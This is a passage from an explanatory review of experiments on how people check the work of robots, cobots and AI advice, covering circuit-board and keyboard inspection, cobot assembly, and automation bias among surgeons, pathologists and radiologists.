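Independence means that the second inspector is as likely to find a defect the first one missed as any other defect. Otherwise, *b* has to be the share of the first inspector's missed defects that the second one finds. That share was 66% for people who worked after the robot, when it could have been 85%.

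The share can fall even if both inspectors do their best, because some defects are hard for anyone to see. Suppose half of all defects are easy to see and half are hard, and each inspector finds 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. These figures are invented, but they give each inspector the same 70% as in Cymek's example. Together, two such inspectors find 85% of the defects instead of 91%, because they tend to miss the same ones.

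Shared difficulty cannot explain the circuit-board result, because both groups had the same five defects to find, and people working alone found these five slightly more often than they found defects in general. It could matter a good deal on a real production line. Cymek and colleagues write that robotic vision systems occasionally miss the finest cracks or mistake dust and oil for cracks, and that people can often tell the difference. If so, the robot and the person have different weaknesses, and their checks are close to independent. But if a crack is too fine for both the camera and the eye, the second check will add little, however carefully the person looks.

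People do not readily allow for overlap between a machine's information and their own. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professional radiologists mistakenly treated an AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. An inspector who makes the same mistake with a robot will be too confident in a board that both have passed.

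### When people remove correct marks

The calculation above fails if people reject the machine's correct judgements, and factory workers sometimes do. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested the workers of one shift at a Siemens electronics factory. Each worker had 35 minutes to inspect 200 product images on a screen, each shown next to a picture of a faultless product and an AI's quality score between 0 and 100. The task copied a real inspection job at the factory but involved no robot.

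The AI alone found 92.9% of the defective products, while workers who saw its scores found 82.0%. These workers corrected 86.4% of the AI's wrong predictions but overruled 6.5% of its right ones, which were far more numerous. A second group, who also saw a heatmap of where the AI located the possible defect, overruled only 1.4% of the right predictions and found 93.0% of the defective products. Nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the scores made workers miss defects they would otherwise have found.

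If the students in Berlin had removed 6.5% of Panda's 91 correct marks, they and the robot together would have missed between seven and eight defects, more than the robot missed alone. Cymek and colleagues do not report how many correct marks the students removed, but the number was probably small, because a mark around a visible crack is harder to dismiss than a score alone. A second inspector can still do harm by trusting the first check too little, which did more damage at the factory than trusting it too much.

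### When the first inspector is a person

Before the robot experiment, Cymek and Manzey had studied the same problem in pairs of people. In their 2022 experiments, as Cymek describes them, participants did three tasks in a simulated chemical plant, including checking product quality. Some checked products that another person had already checked. When they could see that person's ratings, which were nearly always right, they checked much less than people working alone and missed more faulty products. They checked as much as people working alone when they could not see the ratings.

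The people who checked less did not put more effort into their other tasks. This fits better with the idea that they saw little point in checking than with the idea that they shifted their attention to more urgent work. In both experiments, however, the pairs found more faulty products than one person did.

Pairs may find no more failures than one person working alone. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), another of Cymek's experiments, two people monitored the same automation at the same time. When they did not expect individual feedback, each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together they did no better than one person. With individual feedback, most of the loss disappeared. For example, if a person alone would find 80% of the failures, a drop of a quarter brings each member of the pair down to 60%. Two independent checks at that rate find 84%, so the second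 person adds only four percentage points, and less if both tend to skip the same things.

Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing tasks, so they are the closest human counterpart to the circuit-board task. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. The set contained only 36 Es, nine in each block of 80 images. As in the circuit-board task, participants had to move a sharpening window over each image. A coloured frame warned them when they were taking too long.

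In the first experiment, with 60 participants, the double-check was blinded. Neither the first nor the second inspector put in less effort or found fewer targets than people working alone. Of the nine targets in each block, people working alone found 3.58 on average, and pairs found 6.38 between them. Pairs also raised more false alarms over the whole session, 3.0 against 1.6.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from the first inspectors. Cymek had scripted these marks to be complete for three blocks and absent in the fourth.

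| Position | Seconds per image | Targets found in the fourth block, out of 9 | False alarms in 320 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7.62 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| First inspector | 8.89 | 4.00 | 3.84 |
| Second inspector | 7.02 | 3.05 | 0.42 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, so by the usual definition they were not loafing. Part of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, perhaps because they knew that somebody would see their marks. The groups did not differ significantly in targets found either. With 19 people in each group, this study too could have missed moderate differences.

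The clearest effect was on false alarms. Second inspectors raised about a quarter as many as people working alone, which suggests that they added a mark only when they were quite sure. This caution reduces unnecessary rejections, but it could also make an inspector pass over a faint scratch that the first check had left unmarked.

People missed more defects after a robot than after another person, possibly because the two first inspectors failed in different ways. The scripted colleague stopped marking defects altogether, and 80 images without a mark might make anyone suspicious. Second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in that last block. The robot still marked 19 defects in its bad block, so its failure was much less noticeable.

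The quality of the first check matters in other experiments too. Cymek describes a study in which people proofread documents after somebody else. They spent less time and missed more errors only when the first reader had been highly reliable. In another study, people inspected ultrasound images of a copper part after a colleague had checked them. The researchers told some of these people that the colleague was highly experienced. This made no difference, because the colleague found only 66% of the flaws and the second inspectors could see that the check was poor. A robot's reputation therefore probably matters less than the long run of correct marks that an inspector has watched it make.

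### The robot or the red marks

The two groups in the circuit-board experiment differed in several ways. People in the robot group had a partner, the partner was a robot, its picture was on their screen, and they saw its marks. No group saw the same marks from a human colleague or ordinary software, so the experiment alone cannot show that it mattered that the partner was a robot.

Having a partner does not seem to be enough to make people inspect less well, since people in the blinded experiments knew they had one and worked as hard as ever. Marks showing where to look do seem able to have this effect, even without a partner. Radiologists often use software that highlights suspicious areas in a mammogram. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes earlier experiments in which Kunar's group trained people with no medical background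 to search mammograms with such marks. These people found more cancers when the marks were right, but missed many more when the software failed to mark a cancer. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, call this the over-reliance effect.

Some of those misses may have had a different cause from the ones in Berlin. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* discusses the possibility that a misplaced mark makes people stop searching too soon. Panda never misplaced a mark, and the people who worked after it did not stop searching sooner than the others.

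The rarity of defects could explain the circuit-board result even if nobody loafed, because people often miss things that seldom appear. In an experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, which Kunar recounts, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. For the students who worked alone, about a quarter of the boards had a defect to find. Those who worked after the robot had no defects left to find in the first 240 images, then five in the last 80. They missed 34% of these, while the students working alone missed 15%. The similarity to Wolfe's figures may be a coincidence, since the tasks were different, but any good first check, by a person or a robot, makes the remaining defects rare.

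Wolfe and a colleague attribute the effect partly to people giving up sooner and partly to their needing more evidence before they report a target. The students did not give up sooner, so the need for more evidence is the more likely cause here. It would also explain why Cymek's second inspectors raised few false alarms. The circuit-board article does not give the number of false alarms, which would have helped to test this explanation.

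Experiments that change only the stated source of advice also suggest that the source matters less than whether the advice is right. In *Do as AI say*, physicians made diagnoses with advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Wrong advice made them much less accurate, and the label made no significant difference. In an experiment reported by PsyPost, more than 1,300 Greek teachers graded work that already carried a wrong score, attributed to either an AI or a colleague. According to Silicon Canals, the teachers stayed close to that score under either label, and the label mattered only when the score was too harsh. Neither experiment involved a robot or a search for defects.

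One experiment, reported in *Social Loafing with Robots* (Onnasch and Panayotidis, 2020), did compare a robot partner with a human one. People filled gift bags with cotton balls of a given number and colour, once working separately from the partner and once as a team with a shared collection box. Neither the type of partner nor the teamwork affected how many bags people filled or how many mistakes they made, but they reported the least effort when they worked in a team with the robot.

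This is almost the reverse of the circuit-board result, in which people reported full effort but performed worse. The two experiments share an author and a hypothesis, but neither replicates the other's finding. The difference may be due to the tasks, because anyone can see immediately whether somebody is filling bags, whereas a person can move a mouse over a circuit board without thinking about it. Participants also thought the robot filled bags less well than the human partner did, and people have less reason to loaf when their partner is weak.

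Later experiments with AI teammates give mixed results, and none repeats the circuit-board design. Elshan, De Vreede and colleagues (2025), in *Idle Minds*, found that an AI's effect on loafing depended on how present it seemed and how confident people were in their own knowledge. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people with an AI teammate put in extra effort, using their remote controls more than people in all-human teams did, apparently to make up for what they saw as the AI's shortcomings, but their teams performed worse.

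*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes four studies in which people felt more responsible when working with an AI than with another person. In the first, 302 participants considered a case of discrimination in bank lending and rated their responsibility at 48 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. This counts against the idea that people just hand responsibility over to a machine, but it is little evidence of how well they check its work. The students who inspected boards after the Panda robot also felt responsible for them, yet on average they missed a third of the defects it had left.

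## Noticing a cobot's mistakes during assembly

The students in the circuit-board experiment judged pictures and never touched anything the robot had handled. At an assembly bench, people handle every part a cobot delivers, including the wrong ones, as they build the product. The keyboard experiment in *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* tested this situation with a working cobot, and about half the students repeatedly took wrong keys that it had laid out for them.

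### The keyboard experiment

Forty Dutch students each played the operator in a small keyboard factory, with a researcher as the foreman. Most of them (34) were studying for a technical bachelor's degree, and they had little or no recent experience with cobots.

The order was for two keyboards of one type and three of another, to imitate a factory that makes small batches of varied products. For each keyboard, the student picked up an empty frame, checked its barcode against the manual, collected the 40 keys, fitted them, inspected the result and handed it in. The foreman sent a faulty keyboard back once for repair. The students first made all five keyboards by hand. After a break, they made the same five with a UR5, a cobot arm with a gripper and a camera. It could fetch the frame, scan the barcode, collect the keys and lay them out in order, and inspect the finished keyboard, but the student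 still had to fit the keys.

The students drew cards to determine how much control they would have:

- **Pause only (15 students).** The cobot did all four of its tasks at a fixed, moderate speed, and the student could only pause it.
- **Speed and tasks (13 students).** The student could also change the cobot's speed and take tasks back from it.
- **Programs (12 students).** The student could do all of this and also add, remove or change commands in the cobot's programs.

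The researchers encouraged the students to use these options but did not tell them how well they had done by hand, so the students had to judge for themselves whether the cobot was helping. An assistant was there to answer questions.

One of the cobot's two programs contained a planted fault that made it collect three wrong keys. The correct response was to leave those keys in the sockets where the cobot had delivered them. The experiment checked this three times, and students failed overall if they took at least one wrong key in two of the three checks. The article does not state explicitly which program had the fault, but it was probably the one for the second type of keyboard, which ran three times and would have delivered three wrong keys each time.

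The researchers also interrupted the students' work with the cobot three times to ask about the three levels of situation awareness (perception, understanding and anticipation). To pass a level, a student had to answer two of its three questions correctly.

### How many students took the wrong keys

The researchers could assess 37 of the 40 students on the wrong keys, and 18 of them passed.

| Control over the cobot | Handled most wrong-key checks correctly | Passed all levels of situation awareness | Keyboards made faster than by hand | Keyboards on time and free of errors, compared with by hand |
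|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only | 6 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 16 of 75 | 16 gained, 13 lost |
| Speed and tasks | 4 of 11 | 5 of 13 | 28 of 64 | 8 gained, 8 lost |
| Programs | 8 of 11 | 8 of 12 | 21 of 59 | 7 gained, 11 lost |

In the last column, a gain is a keyboard that a student finished on time and without errors only with the cobot, and a loss is one that they finished this way only by hand. The cobot did not save much time in any group. This is a rather poor result, since the students had already made every keyboard once, which should have helped them.

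Students with poor situation awareness had trouble noticing what was around them or predicting what would happen next, but they generally understood the situation once they had the facts. Their trouble surprised the researchers when it occurred in the pause-only group, where the cobot moved slowly enough for anyone to follow.

Perhaps few of the wrong keys ended up in a finished keyboard, since Wolffgramm and colleagues attribute all 32 losses to lateness and none to a wrong key. Some students may have found the wrong keys while fitting them or in the final inspection, and lost time replacing them. Wrong keys may also have gone into keyboards that the same student had already made late or badly by hand, which would not have changed the count. The experiment therefore shows how many students accepted a wrong key when the cobot delivered it, but not how many wrong keys would have reached a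 customer. The rule was also strict, because taken literally it fails a student who picked up a wrong key, looked at it and put it back.

### A slow cobot and a fast one

The two groups that did badly failed for different reasons, according to the researchers. In the pause-only group, they blame a cobot that was slow and seemed to work flawlessly. The students trailed behind it, assumed its output was correct and let their attention wander. In the speed-and-tasks group, 12 of the 13 students made the cobot faster and then had to catch up with it, which left them no time to look properly at the keys or anything else.

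The second explanation follows from the attention model, because fitting the keys competed for attention with checking them. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count errors under an unreasonable workload as automation bias, but these students chose the speed themselves, though not the deadline. Students making a new type of keyboard by hand for the first time took about seven and a half minutes on average, which was the time limit, so anyone in that position might turn up the speed.

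The first explanation is harder to derive from the model. A slow cobot leaves people time to look at the keys, and the people in 1993 who had only gauges to watch caught nearly every fault. Boredom may be a better explanation than competing work. Hopko and colleagues note in their review of shared-space robotics that performance often declines in long, monotonous tasks and when errors are rare. But the session with the cobot lasted 45 minutes at most, and if the faulty program delivered three wrong keys out of 40, errors did not stay rare.

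Speed was probably not the main problem, because nine of the 12 students in the programs group also sped up the cobot, for four or all five keyboards, and most of that group still passed. The two groups that did badly had nearly the same pass rate, 40% and 36%, so one explanation may cover both. Perhaps most students never expected the cobot to deliver a wrong key. The researchers worked out their explanations afterwards from videos and interviews, and did not measure where the students were looking.

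A better test would vary only the cobot's speed. *Socially interactive industrial robots* comes close. In its assembly task, the robot took about 50 seconds to do its share of the work at the highest speed EU safety rules allowed, while the worker took about half that. The researchers also created a shorter version in which the robot finished first. They expected boredom in the first version and stress in the second, but they measured flow, the feeling of being absorbed in a task, and did not count missed errors. If they had planted a few wrong parts in both versions, they could have tested both explanations for the keyboard results.

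Students may also have skipped checking because the cobot inspected the finished keyboards. It always did this inspection in the pause-only group. In the other groups, students often took back the quick manual steps, such as picking up the frame and scanning the barcode, because they thought they could do them faster. They usually did the fitting themselves but left the cobot to collect the keys and do the final inspection, which the researchers describe as the more cognitive tasks.

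If students expected the camera to catch a wrong key at the end, they had some excuse for not looking at the start. But if the inspection used the same faulty list of keys, it would have missed the wrong ones and added no protection against that mistake. The article does not report whether the cobot's inspection flagged the planted keys.

The students could always pause the cobot to give themselves time to check, but they rarely did. In the pause-only group, three of the 15 paused it, once or twice each, to look over their own work, verify what it had delivered or catch up. In the programs group, only one pause occurred in the 54 keyboards that the researchers could analyse. (These counts leave out pauses that were a direct response to the wrong keys.)

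### Did programming the cobot keep students alert?

Wolffgramm and colleagues conclude that students were least complacent when they had the most control. They suggest that students who were free to explore the cobot's programs paid more attention to what it was doing.

The groups are too small to establish this. A Fisher exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.13 for the difference between the programs group (8 of 11) and the pause-only group (6 of 15), and about 0.20 for the difference between the programs group and the speed-and-tasks group. Both values are calculated here from the published counts. The researchers call the sample relatively small and recommend a follow-up study that can test the differences properly.

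How the students passed is a bigger problem. Half of the programs group changed at least one program, and some of them removed the command to collect the wrong keys, which the researchers counted as a pass. This is partly fair, because a student who removes the faulty command has usually noticed a problem, and correcting the cause is better than repeatedly leaving the wrong keys in their sockets. But after removing the command, a student no longer had to notice wrong keys on later keyboards, whereas students in the other groups had to notice them each time. A student could take the wrong keys in the first check, delete the command and pass the remaining two checks without looking at the keys.

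The article does not report how many students passed this way. If three of the eight who passed did so, and would otherwise have failed, the group's pass rate would drop from 73% to 45%, close to the pause-only group's 40%.

Situation awareness is a useful cross-check because students could not answer questions about what was happening at the bench by deleting a command. In the programs group, 67% of students passed all levels, only slightly more than the 60% in the pause-only group. The speed-and-tasks group was well behind at 38%, but with so few students its difference from the programs group could be chance too (p is about 0.24). The evidence that programming made students more alert is therefore weak, especially in comparison with the pause-only group, which had the least control.

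Programming also introduced new faults. Two students who edited a program without help ended up with a cobot that left out keys or stopped in unexpected places. Six others said they deliberately left the programs alone because of the seven-and-a-half-minute deadline. One of them wanted to find out how a program worked, but remembered the deadline and carried on with the keyboard. Anyone who hopes to reduce complacency by giving operators control would have to allow them time to use it.

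Only four of the 40 students did better overall with the cobot than by hand, according to the researchers' combined standard, which covered speed, quality, the appeal of the work and alertness. Two of the four were in the programs group, and one was in each of the two groups with less control.

### What the wrong keys can show

The failure rate is high, but there is no unaided rate to compare it with, because the students picked their own keys in the manual session. If a colleague had laid out the same keys with the same three mistakes, and half the students had taken those too, the result would be about how people treat prepared parts in general and would have little to do with the cobot. The experiment does show that many people accept a cobot's output uncritically.

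It is also debatable whether the students were wrong to check so little. In the earlier example, which used invented times, glancing at every key saved time if more than about 3.7% of the keys were wrong. Three wrong keys out of 40 is 7.5%, so glancing would have saved time on those keyboards. However, the students could not know the error rate until they had noticed the first wrong key, and a student who never looked would not find out that checking had become worthwhile.

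### Experiments in which cobots reduce errors

Other experiments with cobots have measured mistakes in assembly, with more favourable results. However, they mostly count the person's mistakes, and a cobot can reduce these while its own mistakes go unnoticed.

In *The impacts of human-cobot collaboration on perceived cognitive load and usability*, Fournier, Kilgus and colleagues (2022) asked people to copy three small models in Duplo bricks. Thirty-two people worked alone and 22 worked with YuMi, a two-armed cobot that placed some of the bricks and tracked the model with a camera. People working with the cobot made two errors on average, compared with eight for people working alone. They took much longer, 136 seconds per model against 55, partly because they had to wait whenever the cobot stopped to take a picture, but they felt less rushed.

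In this experiment, the cobot checked the person's work. It showed a message on a screen when somebody had misplaced a brick, and could place another brick to make up for the mistake. That is an advantage of working with a cobot, but it is little evidence of whether people notice when the cobot is wrong. The researchers also counted an error only when somebody placed a brick, removed it and replaced it. A misplaced brick that nobody noticed would not count, so a person who had stopped checking could appear to make fewer errors. People with the cobot also placed fewer bricks themselves, so they had fewer chances to make errors. The groups were not entirely comparable either, because the researchers recruited the people working alone in April and the others in May, when the cobot was ready.

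In a larger experiment, reported in *Human-Cobot collaboration's impact on success, time completion, errors, workload, gestures and acceptability*, Fournier, Jeoffrion and colleagues (2024) had 120 participants build a simple and a complex Duplo model with either a human partner or the cobot YuMi. Participants also had to solve simple sums while building the complex model. This time an error was any brick in the wrong place, and the number of errors did not differ significantly between human pairs and human-cobot pairs. The pairs with a cobot were slower but more likely to finish with a perfect copy, and the complex model reduced their success less than it did for human pairs.

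Technical problems affected 71% of the pairs with a cobot, due to either programming faults or the cobot failing to perceive something. The researchers kept these sessions in the analysis, so the good results include them. Encouragingly, this suggests that people can finish a job correctly with a fairly unreliable cobot. But the researchers did not record which problems people noticed. People would easily notice a cobot stalling because it failed to see a brick, but they might overlook a wrong brick if the cobot carried on working.

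Both of these tasks took a few minutes. In *Manual assembly and Human–Robot Collaboration in repetitive assembly processes*, Gervasi, Capponi and colleagues (2023) studied shifts closer in length to a working day. Twelve groups of three young people each worked two four-hour shifts, one assembling tile cutters by hand and one with a cobot, in random order. In each group, one person assembled the tile cutters, another watched for mistakes in the process and the third checked the finished products. The cobot fetched and held the larger parts, and the assembler did the screwing and fitting.

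The shift with the cobot had significantly fewer process defects, such as dropped washers or misplaced parts, both before the break (p = 0.02) and after it (p = 0.007). It also had slightly fewer defects in the finished products, but this difference was not significant. Part of the improvement may reflect lower output, because the researchers compared total numbers of defects, and the groups carried out 705 assemblies with the cobot against 928 by hand. At the same defect rate per tile cutter, the total would have been about a quarter lower with the cobot.

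Output cannot explain the whole pattern, because the kinds of mistakes changed too. Putting a part in the wrong position accounted for 27% of human process defects when people worked by hand and 18% when they worked with the cobot. Gervasi and colleagues explain that the cobot always presented the parts in the same order and position, which reminded people what to do next. Heart-rate measurements suggested people were more relaxed when they worked by hand. The researchers think this may have made them more easily distracted, and that the cobot may have helped them stay attentive.

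The pause-only students at the keyboard bench also let the cobot lead them through the work, and nine of the 15 took wrong keys by following it. The two results are compatible because following a cobot's sequence prevents mistakes when the sequence is right and causes them when it is wrong. In the tile-cutter experiment, the cobot's own failures were mostly emergency stops after it bumped into something, which nobody could mistake for normal operation. A separate person was also watching for mistakes, which is more supervision than most benches would have.

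### When the cobot takes over the difficult part

A smaller experiment with metal polishing suggests how attention may decline while results improve. Sixteen engineering students at Texas A&M University used a joystick to guide a UR10, a larger cobot arm, along an S-shaped path on a metal surface. In one condition, they steered the whole way, and the robot only limited how hard the tool pressed. In the other, it also took over at the two U-turns, the hardest parts, and then handed control back. Each student attended two sessions and made ten passes per condition in each. Before one session, they did a tiring memory test for an hour.

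With more help from the robot, the students strayed an average of 0.4 centimetres from the path instead of 0.8, and worked slightly faster. They also reported being less alert and engaged. Their overall scores for situation awareness fell from 19.6 to 18.3, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Mental fatigue made the students slightly slower but not significantly less accurate.

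The robot made no planted mistakes, so nobody knows whether the less engaged students would have missed one. The polishing students' situation awareness scores also came from a questionnaire about their own experience, whereas the keyboard students answered factual questions that they could get wrong. Polishing also required students to steer between the turns, which may have kept them more involved than someone who only receives finished output. Researchers could easily extend the experiment by having the robot take a turn too wide on a later pass and timing how long people take to stop it.

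### Mistakes that are easy to notice

Researchers often plant robot errors in physical tasks, but usually to study something other than whether people notice them. For example, in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) exposed 54 people to repeated failures and measured their trust in the robot and how intelligent it seemed. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots’ errors*, people clearly distinguished correct from erroneous behaviour when they rated the robots. Ratings like these require errors that people notice, so researchers have little reason to include subtle ones.

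The errors in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) are more like the wrong keys. People built a bench out of pipes and joints from a photo, and asked a robot for each pipe by colour. After at least three requests, the robot once failed to grasp a pipe and once grasped the wrong one. The researchers wanted to know whether a robot could detect its own errors from people's facial reactions, which requires people to notice the errors first. People would probably notice them in this task, because someone who has just asked for a red pipe knows at once that a blue one is wrong. In the keyboard task, the cobot chose the next key without a request from the students, who had to check the manual to find out that it was wrong.

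People may also notice an error sooner if they can feel it. *Error recovery in wearable robotic Co-Grasping* tested a wearable grasping robot rather than a cobot. When it made grasping errors, people recovered from most of them and did not drop significantly more objects than before. An object can fall as soon as the grip loosens, whereas a wrong key stays in its socket and looks much like the other 39.

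## Following wrong advice and losing the skill to judge

A worker who fits a wrong key from a cobot may not have noticed the error, or may have noticed it and decided that the robot must know better. Both mistakes stop if the factory removes the cobot and the worker goes back to using the manual to pick keys. But after a year with the cobot, the worker may have become worse at picking them. Researchers can observe the mistakes while the cobot is running, but they can observe the loss of skill only after it is switched off. Most of the evidence on both comes from hospitals, where software gives advice and a doctor decides whether to follow it, whereas a cobot usually does the work itself.

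### Negligence and deference

Jovchevski and colleagues separate weak from strong automation bias mainly because they think the two deserve different kinds of blame. They regard the weak form, in which the worker never opens the manual, as negligence. The worker means no harm but should have known better, given how easy it was to check and what the job requires. They describe the strong form, in which the worker has seen the mismatch, as epistemic deference, or treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source.

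Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system appear to have deferred to it during the 2003 Iraq War. They reportedly acted on its classification of aircraft as threats, although they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three people.

Whether a worker is negligent depends on whether the evidence was accessible. Jovchevski and colleagues require that somebody with the expertise of the role could have recognised the contradiction with reasonable time and effort. A manual on a terminal at the far end of the hall probably doesn't meet this condition, in which case whoever arranged the workplace is to blame. The same goes for a new employee whom nobody has taught to recognise a bad solder joint.

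Deference is harder to condemn, because it can be the sensible choice. Suppose that the robot and the worker each judge whether a part is good, that the robot is right with probability *r* and the worker with probability *w*, and that their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the robot is right is

*r*(1 − *w*) / [*r*(1 − *w*) + *w*(1 − *r*)]

When *r* is greater than *w*, the robot is right in more than half of its disagreements with the worker. To use invented figures, if the robot is right 99% of the time and the worker 95%, the robot is right in 84% of their disagreements. But a worker comparing a key with a picture in the manual might be right 99.9% of the time, and then the robot is right in only 9%. It may therefore be reasonable for a worker to defer to the robot about a hairline crack, but it is a mistake to defer about a key that plainly doesn't match.

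Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that people who defer may simply lack confidence in their own judgement. They reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's performance warrants, however confident the person is. Their example is a loan officer who thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but isn't sure. The officer follows a scoring system that rates the applicant as high-risk, despite knowing that the system's data include few people with such incomes.

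The example works because the officer knows that the system is weak on this kind of case. In the formula, *r* should be the machine's reliability for cases like the one at hand, which may be much lower than its overall reliability. A worker who knows that the cobot's camera is unreliable on oily parts has a reason to overrule it on an oily part. The reply gives less support for calling deference biased when the worker has no such knowledge. Jovchevski and colleagues also judge deference partly by whether the decision turned out to be wrong, but deferring can be reasonable and still lead to a wrong decision.

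People sometimes follow advice that contradicts their own firm judgement. In a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and co-workers, described by Jovchevski and colleagues, participants studied another player's record and judged whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate themselves. That rose to 44% when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged them to cooperate. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. The experiment was a game between strangers and involved no robot or product to inspect.

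People sometimes defer to automated systems for reasons that have little to do with trust. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment software was reliable but preferred to use it because it reduced the professional risk of their decisions. A factory can create the same incentive by making workers explain every stoppage but never asking about the parts they let through. Jovchevski and colleagues would not call it automation bias when a worker passes a doubtful part for this reason, because the worker is responding to the rules.

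Jovchevski and colleagues object more deeply to the strong form because it interferes with people's autonomy. Someone who fits a part they believe is wrong is acting against their own belief. They concede that this argument is limited, because a worker who trusts the robot more than their own eyes is acting consistently. They ask whether such a worker would trust the robot less as its errors accumulated. They also worry that people may stop seeing themselves as entitled to decide at all, and blame organisations for this as much as individuals.

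They add a moral duty for high-stakes work. A person who is there to judge should not ignore evidence that the system is wrong just because it is usually right. That seems too strict for a keyboard, where a mistake takes a minute to fix with a screwdriver, but reasonable for somebody checking brakes or pacemakers. The duty also doesn't depend on how responsible the person feels. Cavicchi, Abubshait and colleagues (2025) note in *Can humanoid robots be used as a cognitive offloading tool?* that operators may feel less responsible when a robot takes over decisions completely.

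### Surgeons and wrong incision lines

In 2026 Morais, Godbole and colleagues published an experiment in *Surgical Endoscopy* on whether surgeons would catch bad advice about where to cut. According to a newsletter summary, STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), 19 surgeons looked at 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations. Overlays on the frames suggested incisions, which the researchers had made up but presented as an AI's. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 incorrect suggestions (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Overall, they made the right decision 65.4% of the time.

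The surgeons' 60.6% acceptance rate for wrong suggestions is alarming, but it is hard to interpret without their acceptance rate for right ones. A 98% rate for right suggestions would mean they told the two apart fairly well, though they accepted too many wrong ones, while a 60% rate would mean they did not tell them apart at all. The actual gap between the two rates was only 16 percentage points, which is closer to the second case.

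The published percentages imply about 160 correct suggestions. If so, the surgeons caught 28 bad lines and rejected about 37 good ones. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were. The surgeons relied too much on wrong overlays and too little on correct ones. Their judgement still had some value, because rejecting a good line may waste a little time, while cutting along a bad one can injure the patient.

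As in the engine-fire experiment with pilots, the harm done by the machine is only how much worse people do with it than without it, and STITCHES does not report how often the surgeons would have chosen bad lines without the overlays. The experiment shows that the surgeons were poor at rejecting bad suggestions, but not how much the suggestions worsened their choices.

The frames showed robotic operations, but the experiment tested a screen-based aid. Surgical robots usually move as the surgeon steers them, and nobody in the experiment was supervising one. The advice was also wrong about three times in ten, and a factory would be unlikely to keep a cobot that made errors that often.

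A real AI has produced a more favourable result. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, Ishibayashi, Inaki and colleagues (2026) asked 20 surgeons to draw an incision line on images from stomach operations. The AI coloured in the pancreas and nearby blood vessels and left the choice of line to the surgeon. Three experts who had not helped develop the AI then rated the lines. With the AI's help, the odds that an expert would rate a line unsafe fell by about three-quarters, and the average score rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale.

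Every surgeon drew the line first without the AI and then again with it on the same case, so part of the improvement may come from having a second try. The study also had no planted errors, although the AI's outline of the pancreas scored only 0.66 on a measure of overlap where 1 is a perfect match.

Surgeons who are shown where the pancreas is still have to decide where to cut, but if an overlay shows them where to cut, they only have to approve the decision. A cobot that delivers a key goes further, because the worker has to act to undo its choice. If people accept more errors when accepting is easier, workers should accept more of a cobot's errors than surgeons accept from an overlay. However, workers have the key in their hand and can compare it with the manual.

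### How often advice turns a right answer into a wrong one

Researchers can measure the harm of bad advice more directly by asking people for their judgement before showing them the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with an AI's help. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in 67 of the 560 estimates with the AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own earlier assessment. This improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong.

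The AI nevertheless improved the experts' performance overall. This is compatible with the harmful reversals if many other estimates moved part of the way towards a good recommendation, and the statistical analysis did find that the experts gave the AI's figure moderate weight. Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more common, but it made performance fall further when they occurred, which could also happen at any workbench where the cobot sets the pace.

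The 38 spoiled estimates are 7% of all the pathologists' estimates, but the surgeons' 60.6% is a share of the wrong suggestions only, so the two percentages cannot be compared directly. If the pathologists' AI had been wrong 56 times, the 38 reversals would be 68% of its wrong suggestions; if it had been wrong 280 times, they would be 14%.

Experience seems to help, though not reliably. More experienced pathologists depended less on the AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a similar pattern in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

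| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a right suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because these figures compare good advice with bad advice, part of the gap may come from right suggestions helping people, and the harm done by wrong ones could be smaller than it looks. Experience does not always help. In a 1998 study that Jovchevski and colleagues mention, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged.

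Average accuracy can also hide the errors that an AI's advice causes. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and decided who needed a biopsy. They were right 69.8% of the time before seeing the AI's output and 69.2% afterwards. The AI might have changed almost no decisions, or it might have corrected about as many as it made wrong. The review therefore recommends recording each person's first decision, the AI's output and the final decision.

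The AI's accuracy in that experiment ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who held the ultrasound probe. Cobots with cameras have the same weakness. If a worker loads parts at an odd angle, the robot may misjudge them, and the worker then has to catch an error they helped cause.

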